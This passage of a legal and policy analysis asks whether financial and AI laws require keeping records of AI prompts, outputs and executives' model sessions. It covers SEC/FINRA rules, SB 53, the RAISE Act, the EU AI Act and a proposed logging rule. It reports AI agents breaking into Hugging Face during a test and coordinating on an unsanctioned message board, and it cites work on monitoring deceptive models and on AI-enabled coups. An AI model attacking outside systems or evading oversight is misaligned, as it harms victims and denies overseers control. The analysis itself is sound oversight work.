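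The same ruling dismissed part of the SEC's fraud case. The SEC had argued that two representatives committed securities fraud by using off-channel messages to hide their conduct. The judge rejected that theory but allowed the charge that the two had aided the recordkeeping violation. The SEC could therefore pursue them over those messages under the recordkeeping rule, but not under the main anti-fraud rule.

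The opinion did not examine what counts as substantial assistance, so it is unclear how far the ruling reaches. Choe and Patrone, lawyers at Milbank, warn that a court could treat any decision to move a conversation off-channel as aiding the firm's breach. Suppose a client sends a banker a question on WhatsApp and the banker answers there without thinking about the archive. The banker knows the policy, as the Arete representatives did, but is not trying to avoid review. A later court might call that careless rather than reckless, and carelessness is not enough for liability.

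The judge's reasoning did not depend on rank. A managing director who knows the policy and texts to get around it would be in the same position as the Arete representatives, and arguably a worse one, since senior people often help enforce the policy. The theory does require a breach by the firm, so it does not cover messages that the law did not require the firm to keep.

### Whether a prompt is a communication

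Rule 17a-4(b)(4) has two tests. The item must be a communication that the firm received or sent, and it must relate to the firm's business as such. The texts in Arete were clearly communications, so the argument was about the business test. With AI, the communication test is usually the harder one. A banker's request to a chatbot for help with a bond sale plainly concerns the bank's business, but it may not be a communication.

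The argument against treating a prompt as a communication starts with the ordinary meaning of the word, which suggests at least two people. A banker who types into a chatbot is using software. Banks do not archive every formula that staff try in a spreadsheet or every sentence they delete from a letter, and prompts could be similar. The SEC's rule for investment advisers also expressly covers the "internal working papers" behind the performance figures they advertise. The broker-dealer paragraph on communications contains no such words, which suggests that the SEC names working material when it wants firms to keep it.

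One can reasonably reply that the paragraph covers internal communications as well as messages to outsiders, and that a request to a chatbot can look very much like a memo to a junior analyst, which the firm would have to keep. If the chatbot belongs to another company, the banker's words also leave the firm, although normally no person at the other end reads them. The purpose of the rule also favours keeping prompts, since a banker may tell a chatbot things they would never email to a colleague.

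The first view is probably the better reading of the current text, and the second is a good argument for changing it. No court appears to have decided the question. It also applies, to different degrees, to other items that AI tools produce.

**An AI agent's message to a client** is the clearest case of a business record. An agent is software that carries out tasks with little or no human involvement, and a message it sends on a firm's behalf is a message from the firm. According to FINRA guidance quoted by Archive Intel, an archiving software vendor, firms are responsible for what they send, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025) explains that a chatbot's output may fall into any of FINRA's three categories of communication, depending on its audience. Written messages to 25 or fewer retail investors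 within 30 days are correspondence, messages to more than 25 are retail communications, and messages only to institutions are institutional communications. The category affects how a firm must review a message, but firms have to keep messages in all three.

A chatbot's answer that stays on an employee's screen has the same uncertain status as the prompt. Once the employee pastes it into an email, the email is a communication like any other, even if the chatbot wrote all the text.

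An unrecorded video call, like a phone call, leaves a firm with nothing to keep, but an AI tool that listens to the call and writes a summary creates a document. A summary sent to everyone who attended closely resembles an internal memorandum, while one left unread in one person's account is more like private notes. A firm can avoid having to keep summaries by switching the tool off, so a strict rule might leave investigators with fewer records than a lenient one.

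### What FINRA and the SEC's staff have told firms

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the annual oversight report it published in December 2025, says that FINRA's rules are technologically neutral and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. It gives the rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing as examples of those that can apply. It also says that a firm's monitoring of its AI tools "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", and mentions tracking which version of a model the firm used and when.

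Some commentators took this to mean that firms now had to keep prompts. Archive Intel, which sells archiving software, disagreed. It pointed out that the idea rests on one sentence about how a firm governs its own AI systems, in a list of practices that firms "may want to consider". The company would presumably sell more software if the broader reading were right, which makes its narrower one more believable. FINRA's wording also supports the narrower reading, because a regulator that meant to create a duty would not have written "may".

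The firms' own advisers read the position similarly. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a July panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers, organised by the technology firm Red Oak. The panellists said that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention requirements specific to AI, but that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. That principle helps with an email that a model drafted but is less helpful for a prompt, because when a person does the work there is no prompt, and often no written instruction.

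FINRA's supervision rule may matter more here than its recordkeeping rule. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. If hundreds of bankers draft client documents with a chatbot and nobody can see what they asked it, the firm will struggle to show that it supervises that work. Logging prompts is the obvious remedy, though a firm could instead review the finished documents closely. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) also advises firms to provide approved AI tools so that staff do not turn to unapproved ones, a problem it calls "off-channel" use, the term used in the texting cases.

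In its 2025 report, FINRA asked firms to think about how to track what AI agents do. It went a little further in its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, suggesting that firms keep detailed activity logs, give agents only narrow access to their systems, keep them out of trading and payment systems, and give someone clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of its member firms had told it they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. FINRA worries that agents drift beyond their intended tasks and compound their own errors, while leaving little for anyone to audit.

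Unlike an archive of messages, an activity log shows what the software did, including steps that involved no message to anyone. It therefore comes closer to the record an outsider would want of an AI executive's sessions. But FINRA has only suggested keeping such logs, and its concern is with agents that go wrong rather than with a senior person who uses one for an improper purpose.

The SEC's staff have said less. Brian Daly, who directs its investment management division, acknowledged that AI-generated records had worsened confusion over which electronic communications advisers must keep. He invited firms to ask for guidance or a no-action letter, in which the staff promise not to recommend enforcement over a described practice. A letter about prompts would give the industry a quick answer, though a later commission could withdraw it. Atkins told a House committee that the agency was reviewing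 which digital communications it expects firms to keep and wanted more uniform standards, as Rietig reports for the law firm Reed Smith.

### Proposals to write AI into or out of the rules

In July 2023, under Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in what it called predictive data analytics. It was concerned that brokers' and advisers' software might steer investors towards choices that made the firm more money. The rule would have required firms to identify such conflicts and remove or neutralise them. Firms would also have had to keep new records, including the date and reason each time someone altered, overrode or disabled the technology.

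The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. It would not have settled the status of prompts, because it covered technology that firms use to interact with investors, and a banker drafting a document with a chatbot is not interacting with an investor. Its record of overrides is still the part most worth remembering, because a usage log at an AI company would need the same protection.

The securities industry wants to go in the opposite direction. SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), a letter to Atkins, asks the SEC, among other changes, to exclude AI-generated meeting summaries and transcripts from its recordkeeping rules, along with "any inputs into and outputs from any artificial intelligence platforms or tools". SIFMA argues in a footnote that inputs and outputs are not communications between natural persons, and that firms do not exchange them with customers,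 investors or other brokers.

That reason works for a prompt, but not for many outputs. When an AI agent emails a customer, the email is an output that the customer receives. SIFMA's draft rule text has the same gap, because it covers messages between a customer and a person who must register with the brokerage. If no registered person wrote or sent the agent's email, the firm could argue that it need not keep it. SIFMA may not have intended this, and it said that firms' duty to supervise communications would not change. Yet the draft would remove the duty to keep messages where a human is least likely to have read them before they went out.

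The general list of exclusions in SIFMA's letter includes AI inputs and outputs, but the list in its draft text for broker-dealers does not. There, SIFMA relies on the definition of a covered message to exclude them. If the SEC adopts the draft without the footnote, firms and examiners could argue about prompts again.

In *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025), Gibson Dunn thought that the current chairman and commissioners might be receptive to the request, but noted that the SEC had formally revised Rule 17a-4 as recently as 2022 and had long defended strong recordkeeping. Proskauer's *SEC 2026 Agenda* (2026) describes two recordkeeping proposals on the SEC's July 2026 agenda, one on the "business as such" test for broker-dealers and the other on the advisers' rule. Sidley reports that the agency labelled both as deregulatory, which suggests that it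 means to narrow the requirements. The broker-dealer proposal does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. A clearer definition of "business as such" would still leave the status of prompts open unless the SEC also said what a communication is.

### An example: drafting the terms of a bond sale

Suppose a company wants to sell $500 million of seven-year bonds, and its treasurer emails a managing director at a bank's broker-dealer arm to ask for terms. The managing director describes the client to the bank's own chatbot and asks for a draft. The draft looks too generous to the client, so the managing director asks the chatbot how high an interest rate the treasurer would accept before trying another bank. The chatbot suggests a rate 0.1 percentage points higher. The managing director sends the revised draft to a colleague, gets a supervisor's approval by email and sends the terms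 to the treasurer. The managing director and treasurer discuss the terms on a video call, which an AI tool summarises, and an AI agent then emails the treasurer a revised timetable.

| Item | Must the bank keep it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The treasurer's email | Yes | The firm received a communication about its securities business |
| The managing director's prompts | Unclear, probably not | No person received them |
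| Drafts that stay in the chatbot | Unclear, probably not | They resemble unsent drafts |
| The draft sent to a colleague | Yes | The rule covers internal communications |
| The supervisor's approval | Yes | The rule covers approvals of what the firm sends |
| The terms sent to the treasurer | Yes | It does not matter who or what drafted them |
| A call summary that nobody shares | Unclear | It resembles private notes of a conversation |
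| A call summary sent to the team | Very probably | It works as an internal memorandum |
| The agent's email about the timetable | Very probably | The firm sent it, though SIFMA would exempt logistics |
| The signed agreement with the client | Yes | Another paragraph of Rule 17a-4 covers written agreements |

An examiner who opens the archive a year later finds a request, a draft, an approval and an offer, all of which look ordinary. The second prompt is the only written sign of how the bank arrived at the extra 0.1 points, which cost the client $500,000 a year, or $3.5 million over the life of the bonds. The question may have been proper, since banks have to balance the borrower's wish for a low rate against the investors' wish for a high one. But an investigator checking whether the bank had treated the client fairly would learn more from that prompt than from all the emails.

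If the managing director had texted the same question to an analyst, the bank would have had to keep the message. The content and purpose are the same, but the bank's duty to keep the exchange depends on whether a person or a model replied. As staff hand more of this work to models, the bank's archive will hold less of the reasoning behind it, even if everyone follows the rules. A recording duty for AI companies would miss most of what it was meant to capture unless it explicitly named prompts and answers.

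The bank may have a log of the prompts anyway, because many systems store them by default or because the bank has followed FINRA's suggestion. An investigator could then ask for the log, and SEC examiners can probably read it too, since their right to inspect a registered firm's records extends beyond those the rules require it to keep. A cautious firm therefore has a reason to store less, because deleting prompts after a week breaks no clear rule, while keeping them for three years gives examiners more to read. But once the firm expects an investigation, it must stop deleting anything relevant.

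Suppose the managing director had used a personal chatbot account on a private phone, against the bank's policy, so that nobody at the bank would see the question about the rate. This resembles the Arete representatives' texting, since they also knew the policy and wanted to avoid review. But if a prompt is not a communication, the bank has not lost any record that the law required it to keep. The managing director has therefore not aided a recordkeeping violation, and the charge that the judge allowed in Arete would probably fail. The bank could still dismiss the managing director for breaking its policy or for giving a client's confidential plans to an outside company, and FINRA could ask whether the bank had a reasonable system for supervising its staff's use of AI.

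## What frontier AI developers must record today

It is debatable whether recordkeeping rules require a bank to keep the prompts its staff type into an AI tool, but no comparable rule applies to the companies that build the tools. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to write down how they manage the risks of their models and to report serious accidents. None of the three requires a developer to record which employee used a model or what that person asked for, so each company can choose whether to log even its chief executive's sessions.

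### Records of the model and records of the person

A log of a model's behaviour shows what the model did, including the text it produced, the commands it ran and often the reasoning it wrote out. Developers use these logs to check whether a model has deceived someone or gone beyond its instructions. A usage log shows who used the model, when, what they asked for and what they got. One stored session can serve both purposes if it includes the user's account name, but a company may remove the name, or delete the session once its engineers have finished with it.

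Software that looks for misbehaving models checks whether a model has departed from its instructions, so it may miss misconduct by the person giving them. Suppose a chief executive asks an unreleased model which directors are likely to oppose a merger and how to put pressure on each of them. If the model does as it is told, the software may raise no alarm. To notice the problem, someone would have to read the session with the executive's conduct in mind, and the log would have to identify the executive.

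Developers evidently keep detailed records of how their models behave, at least in tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR counted about 1,200 agents that had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 that had joined the attack. METR almost certainly needed stored copies of what the agents wrote and did to make these counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) drew similar conclusions about the reasoning of the company's own models after four break-ins.

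Both investigations concerned software under test, so they are weak evidence that either company keeps a record identifying by name which staff use its models day to day. They are no evidence about whether such a record would include executives. A developer's published safety framework is the natural place to look for an answer, but state law does not require it to include one.

### California and New York

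California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text is in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

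A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including risk from its internal use of its models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

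The risk summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to a record of internal use, but a company could write one without reading any employee's sessions, by testing what the model can do and describing the safeguards around it. SB 53 also requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to outsiders, so a model used only inside the company needs no such report, however heavily its leaders rely on it.

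The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most of what a dishonest executive might do. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight", or evading its developer's or user's control.

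The definition would cover an executive who asked for help with a biological weapon, but probably not one who personally directed a model in a fraud, because directing the model is itself human oversight. A drop in share value doesn't count as property damage either, so the law might not cover a scheme that cost investors billions.

SB 53 sets only one retention period. A developer that redacts part of a published document must keep the full version for five years. The law does not require developers to keep the evidence behind an assessment. The Office of Emergency Services receives what companies send, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect their files, whereas SEC examiners can inspect a broker's. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The attorney general could obtain internal documents during such a lawsuit, but would first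 need grounds to bring it.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. Suppose a company's framework stated that it logged every session with its unreleased models, including the chief executive's. If it quietly exempted the chief executive, the attorney general could seek a penalty. If it openly dropped the promise, and the change was material, it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that never made the promise could not be penalized for breaking it, so a cautious lawyer would advise leaving it out.

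The whistleblower provisions do more to deal with leaders who control the evidence about themselves. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and breaches of the law. It must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses, but the exception does not forbid the company from doing so.

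These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They might not cover an engineer told by an executive to turn off logging for one account. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of law, but turning off a log that no law requires is not in itself a violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its five-year rule for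 redacted material.

The amendments removed several provisions that would have helped an outside investigator. According to an article carried by PYMNTS, the first version had broader duties to retain records, including those of safety tests. It also required an annual independent audit, with a redacted report for the public, and protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who raised safety concerns. Cooley reports that legislators dropped both the audit and the protections.

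In other respects New York is stricter than California. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A large developer will need the regulator's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to give notice. Second and later violations can cost up to $3 million each. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts at least every two years and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs.

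The choice of regulator may matter more than any of these differences. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run the Act and can make rules under it. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could plausibly ask companies how many people can use unreleased models and whether any account is exempt from monitoring. A rule requiring companies to log their leaders' sessions would be harder to defend, because they would have to create new records instead of reporting on what they already have.

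Federal law could override both state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 calling for a minimally burdensome national policy on AI, but Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* explains that the order does not itself override any state law. In January 2026, the attorney general's memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

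In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law mainly concerns discrimination by AI systems, so the case has little direct bearing on SB 53. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the California or New York rules. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describe proposals in the House and Senate that would set national standards.

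### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based, to generally keep technical documentation for the regulator and for businesses that build on the models. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers this duty. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the models from theft, and document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duty.

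The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a way to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must meet the Act's requirements by other means. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Signatories to that chapter must keep a description of each model's design, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after its release. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their management of systemic risk, so that they can show the Commission's AI Office, on request, that they have followed the Code.

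This last duty can reach leaders, since a chief executive who overruled the safety team and ordered a release would surely be making a key decision. But the company would not have to keep the conversations that led to it. If the executive had asked a model for arguments against the safety team's advice, the file could still contain only the decision. The company may also wait to compile the information until the AI Office asks for it, which gives people time to choose what to include.

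According to one of the Code's recitals, information leading up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of it, which is a good reason to keep records before anything goes wrong. Financial regulators require firms to archive messages for much the same reason. The Code, however, requires much less than a general archive. After a serious incident, the company must report the chain of events and analyse the causes, including the inputs that led to the model's harmful outputs. An executive's instructions would belong in that analysis if they had caused the incident. But the company has to report only to the best of its knowledge, and if nobody logged the session, it can report that it lacks the information.

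The Code's glossary, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines "insider threats" to include hostile operations by people with access to sensitive resources, and its first example is senior management. The Code's protections against such insiders mostly concern the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A signatory must run background checks on people who might be able to read or change unreleased weights. It must also keep a register of every device and location that stores these weights, and have a system that sends an alert if someone copies them to an unmanaged device.

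These measures would make it harder for an executive to run a private copy of a model outside the company's systems, but they do little about misuse through an approved account. Signatories must also install software that detects suspicious activity on their networks and devices, though it probably wouldn't flag a chief executive typing questions into an authorised tool.

The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of independent evaluators' tests without permission if doing so would undermine the tests. Any rule requiring a log of every session with an unreleased model would need to protect these tests, perhaps by giving the evaluators control of their part of the log.

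The AI Act does require records that name a person in Article 12, which covers high-risk systems. These systems have separate rules and a later timetable. If a high-risk system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, its log must record when each use started and ended and who verified the results. An AI developer's staff would not come under this rule merely by using a general-purpose model at work, but it shows that EU legislators were willing to require records of individual operators when they considered a use sensitive enough.

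The AI Act may not cover some internal use. According to its preamble, the duties on model providers should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Signatories to the Code agree to consider models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. But that commitment concerns their risk management, and there could still be disputes over whether the Commission can enforce anything when a model never leaves the company.

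On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can request information, access to models and recalls. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the most California can seek for one violation.

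| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Main records | Risk framework, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Same, plus an ownership statement | Model documentation, key risk decisions, incident records |
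| Retention | 5 years, for blacked-out material | 5 years, for blacked-out material | 10 years after release for model documentation; 5 years for incidents |
| Who receives or can demand them | Office of Emergency Services receives them | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives them and can make further rules | AI Office, on request |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
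| Log of each employee's use | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It sold about $81 billion of stock, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A listing brings a company under the Securities Exchange Act, which also authorises the SEC's recordkeeping rules for brokers. But the Act treats a company that only sells its own shares very differently from a broker.

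Section 13(b)(2) requires a listed company to keep books and records that accurately reflect, in reasonable detail, its transactions and its use of its assets. The company must also have internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that management has authorised its transactions. If an executive at a listed AI company spent $10 million of its money on computing power for a private project, the company would have to record the spending truthfully in its accounts, but this section would not require it to keep the prompts the executive typed while using that computing power.

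Some of the duties bind senior people personally. Section 13(b)(5) prohibits anyone from knowingly falsifying these records or getting around the accounting controls. A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the financial controls. These certificates concern the company's accounts, so they would not cover an improper request to a model unless the request was part of a financial fraud. No AI law imposes a similar personal duty on developers' leaders.

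A July 2024 ruling makes the statute's accounting controls provision a poor basis for demanding usage logs. The SEC had claimed that poor cybersecurity at SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had compromised, was a failure of accounting controls. A federal judge in New York rejected that claim, finding that the provision concerns financial accounting. Other courts could disagree. One could argue that the controls should cover who uses a frontier model, because they must ensure that people have access to assets only as management has authorised, and the model is among its developer's most valuable assets. Even if that argument succeeded, access "as management has authorised" would be a weak limit on management.

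Newly listed companies also get time to prepare. Management does not have to publish a formal assessment of the company's financial controls until the second annual report, which for Anthropic will probably come out in early 2028.

A listed AI developer has no general duty to archive its staff's messages or their sessions with models. Being listed does make lawsuits and investigations more likely, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements and the SEC can investigate them. Once the company expects a lawsuit or investigation, it must stop deleting relevant records. A company might have misled investors if it told them it monitored all internal use of its models but had exempted its executives.

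### Regulators asking after the event

The break-ins of summer 2026 led regulators to ask AI companies for records that no examiner had been collecting. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

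The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. It can obtain whatever logs the companies have, but it cannot recover a session that was never logged. Unlike JPMorgan's failure to keep messages, the absence of a log is not itself a violation. The FTC can ask executives under oath how they used their companies' models, but without a log it would have little to check their answers against.

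It also had an event to investigate, since the attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI and the developers disclosed what their agents had done. If an executive used a model to prepare an improper deal, there might be no disclosure and no victim who knew about it, so a regulator would have no reason to send a subpoena.

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission has stronger powers to request documents than states have under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it can examine records the companies were already supposed to keep.

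According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, but the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. The companies may say that their tests were supposed to be simulations, and the Commission may reply that the agents attacked real systems. The outcome of this dispute will also affect records of how executives use models, because the exemption is most likely to apply before release, when only a few people, often including executives, have access.

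## A recordkeeping rule for AI executives, worked through

No law requires a record of what an AI company's leaders ask its models, but several researchers have proposed keeping one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. In the past, anyone who tried this needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers. AI systems could replace those people, and the leaders of an AI company might be the only ones with access to such systems. The report's proposed remedies include logging how a company's staff and leaders use its models.

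Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue that executives need more scrutiny than other insiders because they can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as warnings, but add that junior engineers who train the models are also a risk, since fewer people notice what they do. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls for tamper-proof oversight of all employees at the companies building the most advanced AI. The case for scrutinizing executives rests on reasoning about incentives and on scandals in other industries, because there is no well-documented example of an AI chief executive misusing an unreleased model.

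Other proposals ask companies to describe their monitoring without requiring them to keep any particular record. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for the internal-use reports that developers must prepare under the new AI laws. A developer would tell regulators whether it logs all interactions with its internal models, how many employees and contractors have each level of access, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. These answers would go into a confidential annex, because they could help a malicious insider.

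*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes a similar case for disclosure, partly because insiders could misuse powerful models with no outside oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) recommends oversight teams that can make decisions independently and limits on access to internal systems. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* also calls for monitoring, but its purpose is to catch models that deceive their users, so the monitoring would not necessarily catch a dishonest user.

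Writers on AI have drawn on finance mostly to discuss customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the monitoring of AI use with the rules that make banks identify their clients and watch for money laundering. A guest article in Advisor Perspectives (2026) links the off-channel fines to financial advisers' use of AI tools. No published work appears to apply the SEC's recordkeeping rules to the leaders of AI companies, so the comparison that follows is original analysis that no critic has yet tested.

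### The rule beside its financial model

| Part | Financial rules | Rule for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities and commodities statutes, with SEC and CFTC rules | New statute, with rules written by a regulator |
| Covered people | Staff of every rank | Leaders, people who can change the logging, and users of models without safety filters |
| Record | For brokers, communications about "business as such" | Every session, including what the model did |
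| Point of capture | Approved phones, email and chat | The servers that run the model |
| Storage | Unalterable, or with a full audit trail; 3 years for most brokers' messages | The same, for 5 years |
| Who can hand records over | An outside party or a senior officer | An outside custodian with its own copy |
| Inspection | Examiners, without suspicion | Routine checks for gaps; content for a stated reason |
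| Supervision | Managers, under a reasonable system | A reviewer who answers to independent directors |
| Penalties | Negotiated sums, up to $125 million per firm from the SEC | A share of revenue, and limits on access |
| Personal liability | Aiding a breach or failing to supervise | Knowingly disabling, altering or bypassing the log |

The legal basis is the hardest part to copy. A broker takes on the duty to keep records when it registers, but AI developers have no equivalent registration. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper comes closest to supplying a legal basis. It proposes that regulators oversee the developer and all its activities, including how it watches for sabotage by insiders, instead of one model at a time. This approach suits a log of how executives use models, because the risk comes from the company's conduct and can arise before any model is on sale. The paper leaves open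 how strict the requirements should be.

By July 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all called in writing for regulation of frontier AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Supporting regulation in general doesn't mean they would accept a log of their own sessions. A statute would still be better than a voluntary promise, which a company can drop.

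### Who and what to record

An AI rule could combine the SEC's coverage of every rank with the CFTC's heavier duties for some roles. The full duty would cover the chief executive, other senior officers and directors, and anyone who can change the logging system or approve a release. It would also cover anyone who can use "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety filters and will carry out requests that a public model refuses. Assistants and AI agents working on a covered person's instructions would count as that person. Other staff would have a lighter duty, such as shorter retention, because they have managers and colleagues who can check their work.

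The definition of a record should avoid the word "communication", which has left the status of bankers' prompts in doubt. Skadden's *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (2024) concluded that the SEC's rules probably do not cover text that nobody has sent, while Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, found compelling arguments on both sides. An AI rule can avoid this dispute by defining the record as a session. A session would include everything a covered person submits to one of the company's models, everything the model returns, and any action it takes as a result. The log would also identify the person, time, model version and settings.

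The rule would not need a phrase like "business as such" either. If it covers every session on the company's internal systems, nobody has to decide whether a particular question was business, and nobody can keep a session out of the log by calling it personal. But the log will also contain some private material.

Recording the model version matters because an unreleased model may exist in several forms, and a helpful-only version can give a very different answer from the filtered one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking that the running model is the approved one. An engineer computes a short digital fingerprint from the model's weights and compares it with the one on file. If the two differ, someone has changed or swapped the model.

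### Why AI use is easier to capture than texts

The AI rule's biggest advantage over the finance rules is that use is easier to record, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. The rule could require that a covered person's session not start unless logging is working.

Providers already record much of their customers' use. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring and controlling the use of AI models and found that the technology needed for 15 was in commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter each request and can trace requests to an account. Recording how a few dozen leaders use the models should therefore pose little technical difficulty. However, the evidence comes mostly from the companies' customer documentation and covers little of what they record when their own staff use unreleased models.

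The companies also delete many of these records quickly. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days. These periods may be long enough to catch a customer misusing a model, but an inquiry into a company's leaders could begin years after the event. Keeping the records for five years would match the CFTC's period for written records and the time that US agencies generally have to seek civil penalties.

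Server logs cover only the developer's own systems. If a leader used another company's model or talked the matter over with a colleague, the logs would not record it. Finance has similar gaps, since most brokers' phone calls go unrecorded.

Ansari also warns that the existing tools work only if the organisation running the model cooperates. That is a serious limitation, because a rule for leaders has to work even when they would prefer not to have a record.

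### The missing outside copy

The AI rule is weaker than the financial rule it is based on. JPMorgan's missing texts came to light because people outside the bank had copies, but an executive's sessions with a model would rarely leave copies outside the company. The executive may also have authority over the staff who run the log. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence".

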